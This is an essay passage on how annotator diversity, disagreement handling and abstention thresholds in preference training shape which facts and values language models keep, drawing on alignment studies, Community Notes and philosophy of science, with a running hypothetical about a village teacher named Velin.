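For its survey, OpenAI generated three of the four answers to each prompt to represent different opinions. In ordinary preference training, all the answers are independent samples from one or more models and may be nearly the same. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) show in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that this similarity can defeat the purpose of recruiting diverse annotators.

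Suppose a model mentions Velin's hymns in one biography out of 50. The chance that at least one of four sampled biographies mentions them is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8 percent. In the other 92 percent of cases, none of the four contains the claim, so annotators can't reward it even if they are all local historians, and the reward model learns nothing about hymns from their choice. Preference training may also make the claim rarer, which would give annotators even fewer chances to reward it in the next round.

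Zhang, Milli and colleagues first measured how much people and models vary. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between answers that the researchers had written to express different values. One scale ran from traditional to secular values, and another from security to self-expression. For example, a reply to someone grieving might appeal to the person's faith or offer secular comfort.

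People's choices varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used a judge based on GPT-4o to place the replies on the two scales. In English, the models' replies were almost all secular and self-expressive and matched only 41 percent of people's preferences. A set of four sampled answers included a traditional one 15 percent of the time.

The proposed remedy, negatively correlated sampling, makes each kind of answer less likely once the set contains one like it. The researchers implemented it by asking one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15 to 60 percent, and the share with an answer that emphasized security rose from 30 to 53 percent.

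A training experiment tested whether the candidate answers alone could make this much difference. The researchers paired prompts from the PRISM dataset with three sets of candidates: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and varied answers from the same Llama model. The GPT-4o judge picked the winners in all three sets, always favouring one chosen value. The researchers then trained two Llama models on each set, using several methods.

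With either of the ordinary sets, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value hardly more than the original models did. With the varied candidates, the judge preferred the fine-tuned models' answers about 70 to 90 percent of the time. Adding 20 more models to the pool therefore had less effect than asking one model for variety. The same judge picked the winners and scored the results, which probably inflates the absolute figures. But this was true in all three conditions, so it can't easily explain the difference between them.

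The experiment used a judge in place of annotators, so it shows what a model could learn from perfectly consistent people, which real annotators are not. For work with real annotators, the researchers published Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see where annotators disagree.

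These tests all concern values, and none measures the number of factual claims. The argument about candidates should also apply to facts, since a reward model can't learn to favour a claim that never appears among them. The remedy is harder to apply, because four answers with different values can all be reasonable, but at most one of four different birth years can be correct. Developers who asked a model for four biographies with different facts would have to check each fact first, because models start inventing facts when they run out of true ones. Annotators could then choose among true claims, and a diverse group might preserve more of them, but Zhang, Milli and colleagues did not test this.

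### Training on one group's ratings

Training copies of the same model on different people's ratings tests the influence of annotators more directly. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five answers to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness. The answers came from a model without safety training, so many were offensive.

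Men rated the answers less toxic than women did, and Black and conservative participants rated them more emotionally aware than White and liberal participants did. The researchers used DPO to train seven models of 1 billion to 14 billion parameters on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings showed more emotional awareness than those trained on conservative or Black participants' ratings. These differences between models were 3 to 5 percentage points.

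These results are good evidence that the choice of annotators changes a model's behaviour, since the prompts, answers and number of ratings were the same in each comparison. They don't show that one group's feedback is better, because GPT-4o-mini scored all the models, and the way it rates emotional awareness may be closer to how liberal and White participants rate it.

How disagreement was handled mattered more than which group gave the ratings. Raters differed on about 85 percent of the answers. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's rating and 0.039 for training only on answers on which all raters agreed. Keeping every rating also provides more training data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because averaging the ratings into one per answer worked almost as well (0.229). Unlike a majority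 vote, an average still reflects the minority's view.

If the same held for facts, a few annotators who knew about Velin's hymns could keep the claim alive even when most of the others doubted it. But averaging would also preserve some influence from annotators who believed a falsehood. Ali and colleagues trained and tested their models only for toxicity and emotional awareness, so their results can't show how averaging affects little-known facts or falsehoods.

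### Notes that opponents both accept

Of these cases, Community Notes on the social network X comes closest to a test on factual claims. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with one another find it helpful.

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed using these ratings as a reward, a method it called "reinforcement learning from community feedback". *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated writer that already learns from the system. It uses a version of Grok further trained on Community Notes data, and volunteers still decide which notes appear. In June 2026, the automated writer wrote 41 percent of all proposed notes and 52 percent of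 those that volunteers rated helpful.

The writer also uses an ordinary Grok model and several filters that discard weak drafts, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training on the ratings. They measure helpfulness, not truth. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 percent of the notes examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. That result supports the rating system, but it doesn't show how accurate a model becomes by learning from the ratings.

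This approach could widen or narrow the range of knowledge. Among posts with a helpful note, 42 percent had notes only from automated writers, so readers of those posts got information that no volunteer had successfully supplied. But requiring agreement between opponents favours claims both sides can accept. A note saying Velin planned the protest would need support from people who usually take the landowner's side. If they withheld it, the claim would stay hidden even if it were true, and a model trained on the ratings would learn not to make it.

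## Arguments about whose judgement should count

Trials can show how a model changes when different people judge it, but which people a developer should ask is partly a philosophical question. Philosophers of science have long had a similar debate about whether a more varied group of researchers produces better knowledge or only a fairer process. González Barman and colleagues argue that variety does both, and that varied annotators would benefit RLHF in the same way. They draw mainly on Helen Longino, Paul Feyerabend and Sandra Harding.

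### Why varied judges might know more

In *How Values Can Be Good for Science*, Longino gives the example of a hormone whose level rises and falls with some behaviour. The correlation is evidence that the hormone causes the behaviour only if we assume that hormones regulate the processes they occur in, rather than being by-products of them. Researchers seldom state such assumptions, and if everyone in a group shares one, nobody there will question it. Longino concludes that knowledge depends on criticism from many perspectives, including some from outside the group.

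Feyerabend, like John Stuart Mill before him, held that a view's weaknesses often become visible only when it is compared with a rival. González Barman and colleagues cite the coronavirus pandemic, when social scientists and managers of retirement homes helped expose problematic assumptions in the experts' models. Harding argued that people's social position affects what they notice. Primatologists, for example, long explained social hierarchies through male behaviour, and recognised the active role of females only when more women entered the field.

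The same could happen with Marta Velin. Annotators who know her district only from the landowner's history may assume that a village teacher would not have organized a rent protest, and so think the claim that she planned it was made up. A descendant of the tenants would be more likely to question that assumption.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Social Epistemology*, however, Harding and most other influential theorists of this school think people gain a better view of society through political engagement and critical work, not automatically by belonging to a group. Alison Wylie, another philosopher it discusses, treats whether a marginalized position helps in a particular field as an empirical question.

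Freedman (2009) objects in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity* that Longino's theory gives a political reason for diversity but no reason to expect more knowledge from it, because objectivity in that theory amounts to people agreeing on standards that depend on context. An annotation experiment could separate the two reasons. If tenants' descendants caught errors about tenant life that other annotators missed, and independent records confirmed the corrections, the descendants would have added knowledge. Nobody has run that experiment. When Anthropic trained a model on principles written by the public, the model's score on a knowledge test hardly changed.

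### Criticism needs more than a varied pool

Longino lists four conditions for useful criticism: recognized places to make it, a willingness to respond and change, shared public standards, and "tempered equality of intellectual authority". Ordinary preference collection falls well short of them. Annotators usually work alone, give no reasons for their choices, and never learn why others chose differently. An annotator descended from a tenant can vote for the claim that Velin planned the protest, but can't mention a letter that supports it.

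González Barman and colleagues propose four changes:

- **Representation:** Developers should decide openly which perspectives and values the annotators need to represent, and involve marginalized groups in the decision. A proportional sample may contain very few members of these groups, so developers might deliberately recruit more of them.
- **Guidance:** A panel of people with varied backgrounds should write the annotators' instructions and monitor how annotators apply them. A group of similar people can plan only for the disagreements they can imagine.
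- **Feedback:** Annotators should be able to discuss answers and revise their judgements over several rounds.
- **Aggregation:** Reward models should treat differences between annotators as information. They might also give more weight to people with relevant expertise or a record of reliability.

Discussion matters most for questions of fact, because it would let the descendant show the letter. González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that it also costs more and slows training. They offer their proposed changes as starting points and have not tested them.

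### Three roles for annotators

Whether annotators should discuss, vote or follow instructions depends on what their judgements are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may hold authority because of whom they represent, which gives the developer a reason to act on their decision whether or not it is correct.

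Suppose a developer has to decide whether to reward the claim that Velin planned the protest. In a representative sample of the district, 40 percent believe the claim and 60 percent reject it, mostly because of the landowner's history. A tenant family owns an unpublished letter in which Velin appears to set out the plan, and two historians have examined it. Applied to this case, Coyne's recommendations look roughly like this:

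| Role | Whom to ask | What to ask | How to combine the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reliably judge as the developer would | Does the claim meet our rules on sources? | One verdict, with disagreement treated as error |
| Evidence about the fact | People who have seen the letter or can assess it | Given what you know, did she plan the protest? | One verdict, with more weight for better-informed people |
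| Evidence about beliefs | A representative sample | Do you believe that she planned it? | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | How should the model treat the dispute? | A fair procedure, such as a majority vote |

If the developer's rule is to state only what a published source supports, extension removes the claim and the letter makes no difference. If the developer wants evidence about the fact, the two historians may outweigh everyone who rejects the claim, because people who have read the same book are repeating one source. If the developer wants evidence about what people believe, the model can truthfully report that the district is divided. A panel with authority might decide that the model should give both accounts and say who holds each, but its vote would not make it true that Velin planned the protest.

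Standard preference training on the sample's choices would typically remove the claim from nearly every biography, so the biographies would reflect neither the letter nor the split in opinion.

Coyne warns that developers often mix the roles. A developer who recruits a representative sample and then removes people for disagreeing with the staff no longer has a representative sample. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which Coyne argues would leave them unsure whether to apply company policy, their own judgement or community standards. This confusion may partly explain why annotators disagree so often. A developer who advertises independent judges but controls the result may also appear to share responsibility for harmful answers while retaining most of it.

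Coyne therefore recommends collecting judgements about different qualities separately and giving each the role that suits it. A claim about a medication dose calls for evidence. For political controversies, Coyne prefers authority, and gives the example of whether a model should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks the decision to refuse needs democratic input. This would allow a panel to make a model withhold a well-established fact. It would be safer to have informed people judge whether a claim is true, and let the public decide how a model should present questions that the evidence leaves open.

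### The cost of being wrong

Even judges who agree on the evidence have to decide how much of it is enough. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argues that scientists should consider the harm each kind of error would do, because with any given test they can reduce one kind only by accepting more of the other.

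Her main example is a 1978 study of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists evaluated the same liver slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. Treating every borderline case as cancer would lead to unnecessarily strict rules that burden industry, while treating none as cancer would lead to lax rules that endanger public health. The paper industry requested the third evaluation, in 1990, in which seven pathologists resorted to majority votes. Maine relaxed its regulation as a result.

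For Douglas, values only help to decide how much evidence to demand for a claim; wanting it to be true is not evidence for it. The penalty for wrong answers, λ, similarly affects how much evidence a model trained to abstain needs before it answers. A developer who sets λ at 3 treats a false statement, knowingly or not, as three times as harmful as the loss of a true one. That is probably too low for drug doses and too high for Velin's hymns. *Gatekeeping* (2026), a partial history of cold fusion, quotes a similar contrast from Douglas's later work. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, whereas courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent.

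The two errors also affect different people. Suppose a well-calibrated model could make 100 claims about landowners, each with a 90 percent chance of being true, and 100 about tenants, each with a 70 percent chance because fewer documents survive. With λ at 3, the model states a claim only if its chance of being true is at least 75 percent. It therefore makes all 100 claims about landowners, of which roughly 90 are true and 10 false, and none about tenants, which withholds roughly 70 truths and prevents roughly 30 falsehoods.

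The tenants' descendants lose most when the model leaves out true claims, but they might also have suffered most from the false claims it would otherwise have made. A lower threshold would therefore not necessarily serve them better, and a developer would have to ask them how they weigh the two harms. The developer may still prefer a higher threshold for its own reasons, because a false claim can embarrass it, while a user who reads "I don't know" rarely discovers that the model had the answer.

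Some philosophers, including Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin, have argued that scientists should leave these value judgements to the people who apply their results. A model could likewise report its confidence and let each user choose a threshold. Douglas replies that scientists make many uncertain choices before they reach a result, and that the people who use the result never see those choices. An annotator deciding whether the evidence supports a borderline claim makes the same kind of choice as a pathologist classifying a borderline slide, and a confidence score trained on the annotator's labels will already reflect that choice.

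The view that values belong in scientific reasoning has gained ground, according to an assessment quoted in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026). But Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, object that thresholds based on social values can be called arbitrary just as any others can. They may be right, but a developer still has to choose a number for λ, because leaving out the penalty sets it to zero, which rewards every guess. If developers publish the number and their reasons for it, other people can at least dispute them.

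### Communities with few documents

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls it testimonial injustice when listeners give a speaker less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice about the speaker's identity. Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024), in *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, cite Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about foul tap water before researchers found alarming levels of lead. Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people lack the shared concepts to explain their own experience, as did women who were sexually harassed before the term "sexual harassment" existed.

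Kay and colleagues extend both ideas to AI. Models trained on web text tend to repeat the views that dominate it, and users may believe the output over the people it misrepresents. Access to knowledge also differs by language. In a 2023 study that Kay and colleagues cite, GPT-3.5 gave a lower death toll for an airstrike on alleged Kurdish militants when asked in Turkish than in Northern Kurdish. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but newer models' claims about several countries also match English accounts better than local ones.

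Fine-tuning can add to the problem. Kay and colleagues argue that members of dominant groups define the ideal assistant, and that training towards their ideal can replace varied voices with a single dominant voice presented as neutral. They also warn that any algorithm that automatically assigns credibility risks testimonial injustice. A fact-checker that rejects whatever a web search can't confirm will reject more true claims about people who left few documents, such as the claim about Velin's hymns.

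This may not be an injustice in Fricker's sense, because a failed search involves no prejudice against anyone. But the tenants' descendants still lose the claim. The thin record may also have an unjust cause, if the landowner could afford to print a history and the tenants could not.

Testimonial injustice means giving people less credibility than they deserve. Some claims deserve little, so the argument doesn't require developers to accept whatever a marginalized community says. It is also compatible with reducing hallucinations, and the same communities stand to gain from fewer of them, because models are especially prone to inventing answers when asked about facts that rarely appear in their training text.

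Kay and colleagues suggest asking communities which false stories discredit them, testing whether models repeat those stories, and having community members judge the results. They also want developers to add these communities' own accounts to training data, with consent, and to look for fine-tuning methods that preserve varied voices. They acknowledge that consultation may achieve little if a developer won't listen.

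### Votes, expertise and excluded views

Critics of varied annotation can fairly object that voting doesn't settle facts, but a vote can be evidence. If 101 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in favour of using more annotators. But if each person has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Extra people also add little if they all rely on the same book. Counting votes on a factual question therefore makes sense only when annotators have some independent knowledge of it. Longino's theory doesn't rely on counting votes, since its test for a claim is whether it survives criticism.

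Experts sometimes vote too, as the seven pathologists did. Their published account called agreement among four of them a consensus, but Douglas points out that it was only a simple majority. A model trained on four-to-three verdicts ought to express uncertainty, but it can learn to do so only if the training data record the split.

A representative sample may also contain nobody who knows much about a given subject. González Barman and colleagues concede that varied feedback could reduce accuracy for this reason. They note that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84 to 51 percent between March and June 2023. They ask whether the model's wide range of users contributed to the drop, but have no evidence that it did.

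Their suggestion of weighting annotators by expertise has a simple mathematical form. If annotators judge a yes-or-no claim independently, and one of them is right with probability q, Bayes' rule gives that person's verdict a weight of

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

An expert who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and someone who is right 55 percent of the time gets 0.20, so the expert counts for as much as eleven such people.

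To set these weights, a developer has to test annotators on questions with known answers, and most of those answers will come from published records. A tenant's descendant could do badly on that test and still know more than anyone else about the letter. Developers would therefore need to assess expertise claim by claim and ask annotators for their reasons. Representation and expertise conflict less when the aim is to gather evidence about facts, because a small panel whose members know different things can be more useful than a proportional sample of the public.

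Some people object that pluralism admits values that should be excluded. *Is Longino's Conception of Objectivity Feminist?* (2020) describes the "Nazi problem", the objection that Longino's theory would require science to cultivate misogynist researchers to balance any feminist bias. González Barman and colleagues accept that racist and sexist values should not guide annotators. They suggest using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to limit which values are acceptable, since many countries already accept it, at least in law.

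The Declaration can be used to exclude values, but it doesn't help with false factual claims. *Inclusion and Objectivity* (Levisohn, 2001) discusses Thabo Mbeki, who as president of South Africa publicly doubted the accepted cause of AIDS, with potentially disastrous consequences for treatment. Longino's conditions suggest that dissenters should get a hearing but must also respond to criticism, and that a claim they merely repeat after others have refuted it doesn't deserve equal weight. Inductive risk supports the same conclusion, because a false claim about the cause of AIDS can lead to deaths.

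*Two Millian Arguments* proposes Longino's critical dialogue as an alternative to the philosopher Philip Kitcher's case for restricting certain kinds of research. A model can do something similar by explaining what the dissenters believed and why other scientists rejected it, without asserting the claim. However, a reward model can't take part in a dialogue, so somebody has to decide beforehand which claims to reward as fact. González Barman and colleagues would have a varied panel set the principles for such decisions, but the developer would still have to choose its members.
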